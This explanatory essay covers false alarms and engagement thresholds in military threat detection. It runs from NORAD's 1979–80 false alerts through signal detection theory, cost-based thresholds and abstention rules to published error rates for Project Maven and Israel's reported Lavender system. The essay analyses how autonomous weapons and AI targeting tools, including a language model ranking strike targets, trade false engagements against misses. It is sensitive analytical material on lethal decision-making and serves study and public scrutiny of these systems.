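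Radars also produce false alarms. On 3 October 1979, a US radar detected an old rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit and reported it as a submarine-launched missile. The Pentagon telephoned William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, and told him of a launch off the coast of Oregon. The call made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call*, from the National Security Archive, a Washington group that publishes declassified records. An old rocket body has no burning motor, so a satellite should not have confirmed a launch.

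Waiting for confirmation takes time. A missile launched from the Soviet Union would have taken about 30 minutes to arrive, and the radars would have detected it several minutes after the satellites did. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have left much less time for confirmation.

Two sensors can also agree that a missile has been launched without settling whether it is a threat. On 15 March 1980, the Soviets launched four missiles during a submarine exercise near the Kuril Islands. In *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning*, Odom (1980) told his superior that the projected "fan" of possible paths for one missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The missiles were real, so another sensor would only have confirmed the launch. Officers needed a better track to learn where that missile was heading and a different sort of evidence to learn why the Soviets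 had fired it.

### The alarms of November 1979 and June 1980

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America, according to the National Security Archive. Somebody had accidentally fed a test scenario into the live computers of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that assesses missile warnings. NORAD passed the warning to other command posts. Missile crews went on high alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders ruled out retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data failed to confirm the attack. National security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski was about to phone President Carter when he learned that the alarm was false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*.

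The next major alarm came from a faulty chip. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. The count then jumped to 200, according to a declassified fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. In less than two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff had seen no missiles. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command centre also received a warning.

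Senators Hart and Goldwater traced what had happened in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980). To check its communication lines, NORAD continually sent the other command posts messages in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. The chip was in the equipment that prepared these messages, and it replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random. NORAD had no display of what it was sending. Three days later, its engineers recreated the fault while looking for the cause, and bomber crews started their engines again.

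Officers at all the command posts decided within minutes that the June warnings were false. Satellites and some of the radars sent data directly to every post as well as through NORAD, and the direct feeds showed nothing. The missile counts in the warnings followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and they differed from one post to another because the chip corrupted each post's messages separately.

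Only the direct sensor data would have been a reliable check in both years. The November test scenario was inside NORAD's own computers, so posts that relied on NORAD's output could have all agreed and all been wrong. A scenario written to imitate an attack would also have looked much more plausible than a screen full of random 2s. In June, the posts happened to disagree, which helped expose the fault. If the chip had sent the same false number everywhere, the three command posts that received NORAD's messages would have seemed to confirm each other while relying on the same bad data.

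The repairs partly addressed this weakness. NORAD changed the format of its line checks and added a display of outgoing warnings. Strategic Air Command had ordered its duty officer to alert crews on any sign of attack, but now told him to compare NORAD's warning with the direct sensor data first, under most conditions. GAO, Congress's auditor, reports in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that software testing moved from the live computers to a separate $16 million test facility. In 1985, however, GAO told Congress that NORAD's system was still reporting false events.

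Officials disagreed about how dangerous the alarms had been. Senators Hart and Goldwater denied that the June incidents had brought the country close to nuclear war, and defended the order to start engines because bombers would have had only minutes to escape. GAO later testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence better supports the senators on the risk of a launch, which would have required many more decisions by senior leaders. But in June one corrupted source was enough to send bomber crews to their aircraft, so the military was not yet applying the two-source rule to that decision.

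### What the published counts measure

Hart and Goldwater also published counts of how often the network had to deal with doubtful signals. In 1979, officers at the command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings and another 78 about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980, they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. Officers also held routine conferences when somebody moved or reconfigured a sensor, so not all of them were false alarms.

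The next level up was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders. Hart and Goldwater list four in 1979 and 1980, one each for the old rocket body, the test scenario, the Soviet exercise and the chip. GAO adds a fifth for 6 June 1980, but according to a White House memo from that day, *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), officials dealt with the alarm without calling one. Nobody had ever convened the highest level, a missile attack conference that would include the president.

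*Science for Peace in the Benefit of Humankind* (2010) gives a much larger figure of 1,152 false alarms of nuclear attack between 1977 and 1984. That is 144 a year, close to the rate of the possible-threat conferences in early 1980, so the figure probably counts the times officers checked a suspicious signal, very few of which would have made anyone think war had begun.

None of these counts gives a false positive rate, because nobody published how many harmless events the sensors observed. They do put an upper limit on precision, since all 147 possible threats in those 18 months turned out not to be attacks. If each had the same chance of being real, that chance was below about 2%, with 95% confidence. The true figure was surely much lower, but 147 harmless alarms cannot show how much lower. If a threat has never occurred, there is no record from which to calculate its base rate.

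### When software merges the sensors

Modern systems increasingly combine sensor data before a person sees them. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes Chinese research on software that merges measurements from several sensors into one judgement about whether an object is a ballistic missile. This can reduce noise, speed up detection and keep the system working if one sensor fails, but it can also make it harder to tell which sensors support the judgement. Richter and Tom think China probably has no firm two-source rule for nuclear use, but they infer this from published research and doctrine and acknowledge they cannot be very confident.

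Software can use Bayes' theorem to merge data from any number of sensors, provided it has a realistic estimate of how often they fail together. Shared equipment makes that estimate difficult. Hayes points out that the US systems that warn of nuclear attack and those that warn of shorter-range missiles in regional wars share some satellites and ground stations, so one fault could affect both.

Suppose that half the false alarms in the example with 4,001 tracks had a common cause. Software that assumed independence would report a 71% chance of a threat, when the right answer was 5%. An officer who saw only the 71% could not discover the error. In June 1980, officers at Strategic Air Command could look at the satellite data themselves.

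## Which mistake is worse, and where should the threshold lie?

An officer who knows that a track has a 71% chance of being hostile still has to decide whether to fire. The decision depends on how bad it would be to shoot down something harmless and how bad to let a real threat through. Designers of an autonomous system have to weigh the same two harms in advance, when they set the threshold at which it acts.

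### Moving the threshold and improving the evidence

Signal detection theory, which grew out of 1940s radar research, separates two causes of error: how well the evidence distinguishes threats from harmless objects, and how much evidence the system requires before it acts.

Suppose a sensor gives every object a score. Harmless objects score 0 on average and threats score 2, and each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap, so every threshold lets some threats through or sets off some false alarms, and usually both. The last column of the table shows a better sensor, for which threats score 3 on average.

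| Threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Recall with the better sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 98% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 16% | 84% | 98% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 50% | 84% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 16% | 50% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate for every possible threshold. It runs from the corner where the alarm never sounds to the opposite corner, where it always sounds. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its own curve. If the first sensor's threshold drops from 2 to 1, it catches another 34 threats per hundred, but its false positive rate rises from 2.3% to 16%. The better sensor has a higher curve, and at a threshold of 2 it catches those extra threats with no additional false alarms.

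Researchers often summarise a detector by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen threat scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless object. The first sensor's area is high, at 0.92, but most of it comes from thresholds that raise far too many false alarms for quiet skies. Only the far left of the curve, where the false alarm rate is lowest, matters in those conditions.

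The distinction also helps explain accidents. Patriot crews learned to fire early, which amounts to a low threshold. The failing friend-or-foe system made friendly aircraft look more like threats, which worsened the curve. Stricter firing rules can fix the first problem, but when the evidence is poor, they also make crews miss more real missiles.

### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that an object is a threat, C_FP the cost of a false engagement and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the system engages, it makes a mistake only when the object is harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it holds fire, it makes a mistake only when the object is a threat, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Engaging is the better choice when

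(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN).

If a false engagement is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10 ÷ 11, or 0.91. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false engagement, the threshold is 1 ÷ 11, or 0.09. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so they can be measured in any unit.

Expressed in odds, the rule is to engage when the odds of a threat exceed C_FP ÷ C_FN. In the earlier example with one hostile track among 4,001, a single alarm left the probability at 2.4%, below even the 0.09 threshold. Two independent alarms raised it to 71%, above the 0.09 threshold but below 0.91. A third independent alarm multiplies the odds by 99 again and raises the probability to 99.6%, which is above both thresholds.

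The formula assumes that shooting always stops the threat. If the interceptor works only half the time, firing prevents only half the expected harm, so C_FN counts for half as much. The two thresholds then rise from 0.91 to 0.95 and from 0.09 to 0.17, which means that firing a less reliable weapon requires stronger evidence of a threat.

The harm done by either mistake can also change during a battle, along with the chance of an attack. Conventional risk analysis combines the probability of an unwanted event with its severity and assumes that the probability stays constant. That assumption does not fit naval operations, according to *Weapons Systems Safety when Deploying AI Technology* (2021), a research summary from the US Naval Postgraduate School.

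### The option of waiting

Some systems can abstain instead of deciding whether something is a threat. The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for them in 1970. In its simplest form, either mistake carries a penalty of 1 and abstaining carries a penalty of c, so the system should decide only when the probability of a threat is below c or above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of c = 0.2, where any probability above 0.8 is enough for a positive decision. The decision is the same whether the true figure is 0.88 or 0.96, so an error in a threat estimate matters only if it moves the estimate across a threshold.

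The same reasoning works with unequal losses. If we assign a loss of 10 to a false engagement, 1 to a miss and 0.3 to a wait, then holding fire has an expected loss of p, the probability that the target is a threat. This is lower than the loss from waiting when p is below 0.30. Engaging has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − p), which is lower than the loss from waiting when p is above 0.97. Between 0.30 and 0.97, waiting has the lowest expected loss.

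Without the option to wait, this system would have engaged at 0.91. Now it asks for more evidence at 0.91 and also at 0.50, where it would previously have held fire. The range in which waiting makes sense shrinks as waiting becomes more expensive:

| Cost of waiting | Hold fire below | Engage above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 0.91 or more | 0.91 | 0.91 |

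*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) sets out a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for waiting varies from case to case. This suits approaching threats, since a ship loses little by watching a distant aircraft but loses a large part of its remaining time by watching one that is ten seconds away. Uber's engineers, by contrast, gave their test car the same one-second delay before emergency braking whether it had six seconds left or one.

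These costs are hard to obtain in practice, as *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) acknowledges. The paper describes a method that finds the two thresholds as points on the ROC curve, and a variant that minimises the cost of errors while limiting the share of cases the system may refuse to decide. Such a limit would be useful where a few officers have to review every case the software passes to them.

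### When evidence arrives over time

Chow's rule treats waiting as a final decision, but a crew that waits will have to decide again a few seconds later. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this version of the problem during the Second World War. In his sequential test, each new observation multiplies the odds of a threat by its likelihood ratio, as an alarm does in Bayes' theorem. The observer keeps looking until the odds rise above an upper boundary, which means "threat", or fall below a lower one, which means "harmless".

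The boundaries depend on the error rates that the designer will accept. If α is the acceptable false positive rate and β the acceptable miss rate, the system decides once the product of the likelihood ratios rises above about (1 − β) ÷ α or falls below about β ÷ (1 − α). For α = 0.1% and β = 1%, these boundaries are 990 and 0.01.

Suppose each look at a track gives a positive reading for 80% of threats and 20% of harmless objects. A positive reading then multiplies the odds that the object is a threat by 4, and a negative one divides them by 4. The test crosses the upper boundary when positive readings outnumber negative ones by five (4⁵ = 1,024), and the lower boundary when negative readings outnumber positive ones by four. On average, it needs about seven looks to dismiss a harmless object and eight to confirm a threat. A test with the number of looks fixed in advance would need 18 to achieve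 about the same error rates.

At one look every five seconds, eight looks take 40 seconds and 18 take 90 seconds, a difference that could matter a great deal to a crew with a minute to decide. The sequential test is faster because it stops early in clear cases and takes more looks only in doubtful ones.

But each look has to supply new evidence. A program that multiplied the odds of a missile each time the same broken transponder failed to reply would soon rate a friendly jet as almost certainly a missile.

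Wald's basic test also has no deadline, so a run of mixed readings can make it last a long time. When a missile is approaching, the system must decide by the last moment when firing can still help. At that moment, the two boundaries have to meet at the simple threshold of C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN). The system should therefore require very strong evidence to fire early on and less as time runs out.

### A missile, an armed person and a nuclear attack

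Most navies have close-in guns that shoot down missiles near the ship, and *Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) counts them as autonomous weapons under the broad definition used by the US Department of Defense and the Red Cross. The case for a low threshold is strongest for these guns, because a missile that gets through may kill dozens of sailors, while a burst fired at a flock of birds wastes ammunition. Waiting is also risky, since supersonic missiles that skim the waves leave very little time to react (Center for Naval Analyses, 2018).

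However, the harm done by a false alarm depends on what the harmless object is. Suppose a missile would kill 30 sailors on average and the only thing that looks like one is a jet with a crew of two. Counting lives alone, the threshold is 2 ÷ 32, or about 0.06. If the ship fired at objects with exactly that probability of being a missile, it would shoot down 15 friendly jets for every missile it stopped, killing 30 people to save 30. Few navies would accept this, which suggests that they don't count only lives, or don't count them equally. If the harmless object is an airliner with 290 people on board, the threshold rises to 0.91. Even a 1% chance that a harmless object is such an airliner adds 2.9 expected deaths to a false engagement, more than the crew of the jet.

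A machine may easily tell a hypersonic missile from an airliner, but telling an insurgent from a local man who keeps a gun for self-defence is much harder (Lewis 2018, *AI and Autonomy in War*).

Human soldiers get such judgements wrong too. On 15 May 2011, US soldiers at an observation post in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw people digging and moving rocks on a nearby ridge. One of them seemed to have a weapon slung over their back, and insurgents had attacked the post every day for a week. The commander approved an attack. It killed one girl and wounded four others, aged 6 to 17, who had been cutting grass with metal sickles. According to CNA, misidentifications like this one accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan.

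If a miss meant the certain death of one soldier and a false engagement the certain death of one civilian, the two mistakes would be equally bad and the threshold would be 0.5. But an armed man on a distant ridge might not kill anyone. If there is a one in ten chance that he will, the expected harm of a miss is a tenth of a death, so a false engagement is ten times as bad and the threshold is 0.91. The daily attacks on the post in Kunar made it more likely that the figures were hostile, but probably didn't raise the probability to 0.91. Lewis also reports an ethical limit on how the two harms are weighed, from the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who hold that an army may not reduce the danger to its own troops by shifting it onto the local population. There are also legal rules for cases of doubt.

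Later changes in Afghanistan suggest that an army can reduce one kind of mistake without making more of the other. From 2009, the international force there put more effort into learning what normal civilian activity looked like in an area, and it placed snipers in advance so that units would depend less on artillery and bombs. Civilian casualties fell, and according to CNA the available data showed no apparent loss of effectiveness or rise in the force's own casualties. Several things changed at once, so it is unclear how much each one contributed. Still, the result is consistent with a move to a better ROC curve, since stricter rules alone would probably have made the force less effective or increased its own casualties.

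The harms of the two mistakes differ most when the suspected threat is a nuclear attack. Retaliating on a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Waiting out a real attack adds less harm, because an early launch would not stop the incoming missiles. It would only save weapons that the attack would destroy on the ground, and submarines at sea could still retaliate afterwards. If starting a war by mistake is 10,000 times as bad as waiting out a real attack, the threshold is a 0.9999 probability that the attack is real. No one could show that a warning network's alarms justify that much confidence, because no real attack has ever tested one.

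Supporters of early launch reply that a country known to wait might invite an attack, and that this risk should count as part of the harm of a miss. It should, but it would have to increase that harm enormously to lower the threshold to a probability that a warning network could establish. Less harmful actions can have much lower thresholds. Starting bomber engines is reversible and does little harm unless the other side takes it for preparation to attack, so it could be reasonable at a probability that would never justify a launch. A warning system therefore needs a separate threshold for each response.

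### Machines that can afford to wait

Soldiers often fire early because they would die if they waited and were wrong. An unmanned machine has nobody aboard who could be killed. For that reason, Larry Lewis, the Center for Naval Analyses researcher who wrote both of the 2018 reports, argued in 2019 that autonomous systems should accept more danger to themselves. Brookings quotes his proposal of "using tactical patience, or allowing the platform to move in closer" to find out whether a threat is real.

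Removing the crew lowers C_FN. If losing the machine is only a tenth as bad as losing a soldier, a 10-to-1 ratio becomes 100 to 1 and the threshold rises from 0.91 to 0.99. Waiting also puts less at risk, so the machine can spend longer gathering evidence. In *The Problem with Killer Robots*, the philosopher Wood gives the example of a possible gunman who may turn out to be a child with a toy gun. Nobody can reasonably expect a soldier to walk up and check, but a robot could. Wood concedes that losing an expensive machine carries some moral weight, since the money could have helped people elsewhere, but doubts that it outweighs a human life.

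The argument works well for a lone scouting drone, but less well for a machine guarding people. An Iron Dome launcher may be unmanned, yet a rocket that gets past it can hit a town. The relevant loss is then whatever the machine protects. CNA asks whether autonomous weapons should have different rules when they defend humans, and notes that US policy already treats some weapons that defend crewed platforms or installations differently. Lewis leaves open whether an unmanned system may use lethal force against people to defend itself. By his own argument, it usually should not, unless losing the machine would leave somebody exposed.

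Waiting also helps only if the people who decide receive the evidence. On 21 February 2010, a Predator drone followed two vehicles, later joined by a third vehicle, for about three and a half hours in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped for the passengers to pray, and drove away until they were about 12 kilometres from the US troops they were supposedly going to attack. Analysts watching the video told the drone's crew that children were present. The troops on the ground never heard this, and helicopters attacked the convoy, causing 23 civilian casualties.

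The Predator was in no danger that would have forced a quick decision, and the extra time produced the right evidence, but this did not save the passengers. A study that CNA cites found that drones in Afghanistan had ten times the rate of civilian casualty incidents of crewed aircraft. Analysts attribute part of the difference to complicated command arrangements and poor information sharing. The figure applies only to that period and setting, and people made the targeting decisions, but it is a serious warning against assuming that a machine's ability to wait will make its users careful.

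Wood argues instead that if a robot can get closer, aim better than any human and risk its own destruction, it seldom needs to kill, and the law of war forbids unnecessary suffering. Wood therefore accepts autonomous weapons only if they are not lethal. This conclusion depends on abilities that Wood merely assumes for the sake of argument, and a robot that cannot reliably recognise a gun may not be able to disarm the person holding one either. But the argument weakens the case for a machine that waits and then kills, because waiting may also make less harmful options possible.

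### Can lives be part of a calculation?

The rule requires a judgement about which mistake is worse and by how much, but not a price for a life. This partly answers the many people who find it offensive to put numbers on deaths. Any threshold already implies such a judgement. A commander who requires 95% certainty is treating a false engagement as 19 times as bad as a miss, even if nobody has written that number down. If people refuse to discuss the ratio, the engineer who picks the setting decides it for them.

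This answer does not meet a deeper objection. In a false engagement an army kills somebody who has done nothing, whereas in a miss the enemy does the killing. Someone who thinks this difference matters morally can raise C_FP, but may also believe that no number of lives saved makes it acceptable to kill innocent people as a matter of policy. In the formula, that belief makes C_FP infinite and the threshold 1, so the system could never fire, because no system is ever completely certain.

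The sum of expected deaths also doesn't show who bears each risk. A low threshold protects the soldiers behind a checkpoint, but it exposes approaching drivers to more false alarms. If lowering it prevents as many expected deaths among soldiers as it adds among drivers, the sum stays the same even though risk has moved from one group to the other.

### Capping false engagements

In the 1930s, the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed a way to choose a decision rule without specifying how many times worse one mistake is than the other. A designer first decides how often false engagements may happen, then looks for the rule that catches the most threats without exceeding that limit. They showed that such a rule exists in many cases. *The Rise of Null Hypothesis Significance Testing (NHST)* (2026) explains that they gave up judging each case on its own in order to control error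 rates over the long run.

A cap on false positives is easier to explain to the public than a ratio of the harms from the two mistakes, and testers can check it using only harmless objects. It also works when nobody knows the base rate. But it can cause a system to miss many threats. With a cap of 1%, the first sensor in the example above would catch only 37% of threats, and the better one 75%. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) illustrates the same problem with COMPAS, software that US courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend.

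That paper proposes letting the system abstain, so that both kinds of error can stay low. If the first sensor may engage no more than 1% of harmless objects and dismiss no more than 1% of threats, it has to leave about 62% of each group undecided. It then decides on only 38% of harmless objects, and the 1% that it engages make up 2.6% of those decisions. The paper measures errors as a share of decided cases, separately for each group, because a single average could hide a high error rate in one of them.

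Capping the false positive rate also weighs one mistake against the other, if only implicitly. At the threshold that gives the first sensor a 1% false positive rate, a threat is about 14 times as likely as a harmless object to produce a score at the threshold. If half of all objects are threats, using this threshold amounts to treating a false engagement as 14 times as bad as a miss, but if only one in 4,001 is a threat, it amounts to treating a miss as about 280 times as bad as a false engagement. A low cap can therefore be reckless where threats are rare. The designer can avoid this by limiting the expected number of false engagements instead of their rate. To expect no more than one false engagement in the 41,000 sorties over Iraq, the limit would have to be about 0.0024% per sortie.

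It is also hard to be sure that a system stays under its cap. Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, shows that a standard way of training such classifiers misses the required level on average. The training picks the rule that looks best on the available data, and some of that rule's apparent success is luck. Huang proposes corrections that meet the requirement either on average or with high probability, and tests them in simulations and on cancer detection.

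If an engineer sets the threshold so that 10 of 1,000 harmless recordings set off the alarm, the measured false-alarm rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. To be about 97% confident that the true rate is below 1%, the engineer could allow only 4 alarms in the 1,000 recordings. The first sensor would then catch about 26% of threats instead of 37%.

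## How often do current systems misjudge?

An engineer with 1,000 labelled recordings can estimate a false-alarm rate and work out how uncertain the estimate is. But for the systems armies now use, outsiders mostly have single percentages from officials, manufacturers or unnamed soldiers. These percentages measure different things, and few come with a description of the test.

### Project Maven

The longest series of published figures is for Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to find objects in drone video. With Palantir's help, it has grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines imagery with other intelligence and proposes targets.

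A few days into Maven's first field trial, in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time. A little over a week into the trial, after several updates, the figure had risen to about 80%, according to an article carried by UAS Vision. Yet more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the programme.

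Both figures could be true of the same software. If a video contains 100 objects, and the software labels 80 of them correctly but also reports 90 that are not there, it has identified 80% of the objects. But only 80 of its 170 detections, or 47%, are right. Early versions did report things that were not there, labelling clouds as flying school buses in Somalia and mistaking trees for people in Afghanistan, according to another review of Manson's book, *Point, click, destroy* (2026).

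The best-known comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report on US Army exercises. According to a Kyiv Independent article carried by Nordot, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, while the Pentagon's Maven software did so about 60% of the time, and 30% in snow. Air Force Times gives the same percentages for objects in general, but puts Maven's accuracy in bad weather or poor visibility below 30%. It attributes the figures to data from the Pentagon, which has little reason to understate its own software's accuracy. But neither article explains who decided what each picture showed, or whether the soldiers and the software saw the same pictures.

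The comparison also leaves out speed. *Point, click, destroy* describes a video in which an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a shepherd walking into the area of a planned drone strike. When the Maven team ran the software on the same video, it detected him in less than a second.

If the 60% is the share of real tanks that Maven recognised, Maven missed 40% of them and the soldiers missed 16%. These figures do not measure how often either mistook a tractor for a tank, an error that could kill a farmer.

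Manson's 2026 book gives newer figures. Models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan managed only 30% in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dusty ground. Long after Maven arrived in Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. This is the most useful published figure on Maven because it relates false positives to the area searched. It would be more useful with a definition of "incorrect", since mistaking a truck for a tank is very different from mistaking a rock for one.

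These figures may describe software that the Pentagon has already replaced. In 2021 and 2022 the programme narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine, and image recognition has improved since then. Air Force Times still reported the 60% figure in the present tense in March 2026, but a score from 2024 or earlier is weak evidence about the software that the United States used over Iran this year. The current version may be much better, or it may do worse on unfamiliar terrain. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over Maven's imagery work in 2023, advertises "high accuracy" in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, but that phrase is no substitute for a current error rate.

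Maven now also includes language models. Air Force Times reports that Anthropic's Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. With language models, the system's capacity rose from about 1,000 targets a day to 5,000, according to Manson's account in GZERO Media (2026). These figures measure speed, not how often such a model mistakes a civilian for a combatant. To measure that, testers would have to give the model reports about people whose status they had established by other means, then publish how often it made this error and the reverse.

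### Other target-recognition software

Recognition is harder on a small drone, which has to rely on its own camera and computer. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson says that automatic target recognition "has not been successful" on the autonomous drones the United States is developing. Engineers adapted Maven's algorithms for drones and gave them a huge amount of data on Chinese ships. In 2025 they showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the software could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Manson attributes part of the trouble to late deliveries and the difficulty of fitting software to many kinds of drone, so her assessment is not only about recognition errors.

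She also describes how US planners might accept those errors in a war at sea. They would treat everything inside a closed area of ocean as hostile, so the software would only need to detect ships. Ukrainian forces reportedly did something similar on land near Bakhmut. This approach improves the software's recognition score without making anyone safer. If a fishing boat never received the warning to leave, the software would be correct to identify it as a ship, but attacking it would still be a false engagement.

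Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gives a rare estimate from current combat. He says in the Air Force Times report that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because the rest are camouflaged. He sells semi-autonomous drones, so he has no obvious motive to understate what they can do, but this is one man's estimate and it covers only missed targets. He adds that automatic targeting works well in large offensives, where vehicles are in the open. His company still leaves the final strike decision to an operator to avoid hitting civilians.

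In 2021, US Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson said that one of the service's experimental targeting systems had been right only about 25% of the time in real conditions. He attributed this to training on the wrong data. As with Maven, the published percentage doesn't separate missed targets from harmless objects that the software mistook for targets.

### Lavender

The most disputed error rate concerns people rather than vehicles. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) reports that an Israeli military system of the same name marked suspected members of Palestinian armed groups in Gaza for assassination. The investigation, first published in +972 Magazine, relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to score how likely each person was to be a militant. Democracy Now! reports that the resulting list included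 up to 37,000 people.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged about 90% to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence behind each name.

The reported 10% error rate is the share of marked people whom the checkers considered wrongly marked. At that rate, 3,700 of 37,000 marked people would be mistakes. If roughly 2.2 million residents were not militants, the same 3,700 mistakes would be a false positive rate of about 0.17%, which sounds far more reassuring.

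Sampling adds some uncertainty. If the staff checked 300 people and found 30 errors, the true rate could easily lie between 7% and 14%, or between about 2,600 and 5,100 people. The more serious problem is that the checkers relied on intelligence files rather than independent proof to decide who was a militant, and a larger sample would not have fixed that. According to the officers, Lavender sometimes marked people because they used a phone that had once belonged to an operative. If the checkers relied on the same phone records, they could have counted such a person as a correct identification.

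The officers also disagreed with the army's loose use of the word "operative". One said that the data used to train Lavender included civil defence workers. Another said that the number of people marked kept changing with the definition, and that a broader one brought in police officers. The definition could also change the error rate. For example, if the checkers found 30 errors among 300 people but accepted 45 police and civil defence workers as operatives, counting those 45 as civilians would raise the error rate from 10% to 25%. The 10% figure also applies only to the threshold used when the staff took the sample, and a lower one would probably have added more mistakes.

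One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to make sure the person was male. That check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who merely shared a name with an operative, which was one of the errors the officers described.

The Israeli military rejects this account. In a statement quoted by The Washington Times (2024), it said that it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that the military told the Guardian that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

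Parts of the two accounts could both be true. A database may have no official power to approve targets while busy officers treat it as if it did, and a rule requiring independent checks does not show how long the checks took. But the accounts directly contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the military gives access to its systems. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) concluded that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, which supports the officers' general complaint but not their 10% figure. That figure is best treated as a serious allegation by people who say they used the system.

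Even if the figure is exactly right, it leaves out most of the people at risk, because it counts only those whom Lavender marked. The officers said the army was willing to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one junior militant. None of those deaths would count as a software error. The sample also doesn't show how many militants Lavender missed, because the staff drew it only from people the system had marked.

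### Why a benchmark score is not a false engagement rate

Published tests of target recognition follow stated methods, but their results are far removed from any decision to use force.

Researchers usually grade a detector by its average precision. Karlson and colleagues describe a common version, in which researchers find the best precision the detector achieves at or above each of 11 recall levels from 0% to 100%, then average the results.

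A weapon, however, operates at one threshold, where precision can differ from the average. Suppose one detector has 90% precision at every level of recall, and a second has 100% precision up to 50% recall and 78% above that. Both have an average precision of 90%. If a commander is willing to miss half of the targets, the second detector makes no false detections on this test, while one in ten of the first detector's detections is wrong however high the threshold.

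The score also depends on how much overlap counts as a hit. The detector that Karlson and colleagues tested scored about 91% or 76% depending on that threshold alone. A manufacturer's advertised average precision is therefore incomplete unless it states the overlap required.

The mix of objects in the test matters more for false engagements. The next table assumes that Maven's ten incorrect detections per square kilometre apply everywhere and that the software finds every real vehicle.

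| Real military vehicles per square kilometre | Share of detections that are correct |
|---|---|
| 100 | 91% |
| 10 | 50% |
| 1 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 1% |

Photographs of a crowded tank depot would give results like those in the top row, while a search of farmland would give results closer to those in the bottom row. Researchers have good reason to fill a test set with targets, since they can't learn much about how well a detector recognises tanks by showing it only a few. But the precision they measure holds only where targets are as common as they were in the test.

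Error rates on test sets are also measured per image, whereas a drone may watch the same place for hours. Video often runs at 30 frames a second. At that rate, software that wrongly reports a person in one frame out of 10,000 would raise about 11 false alarms an hour over an empty road, even though it would score nearly perfectly on still images. Requiring a detection in several consecutive frames removes random errors, but helps much less with a rock that resembles a crouching man in every frame.

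The way test images are labelled also limits what the scores can show. If every tank is labelled, including burnt-out wrecks, finding a wreck counts as correct. So does identifying a soldier as a soldier when he has his hands up. Neither counts as a recognition error, though attacking the wreck would waste a weapon and attacking the soldier would be a crime.

A detection usually has to pass a person or a further rule before it leads to an engagement, and benchmarks do not measure this step. A search of 400 square kilometres at Maven's reported rate would produce 4,000 incorrect detections. If operators approved one in 1,000 of these for attack, there would be four false engagements, compared with 200 if they approved one in 20.

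Hit rates are an even less direct measure of how often systems misjudge. If 80 of 100 drones strike the objects they locked onto, the hit rate is 80%, whether those objects were tanks or tractors.

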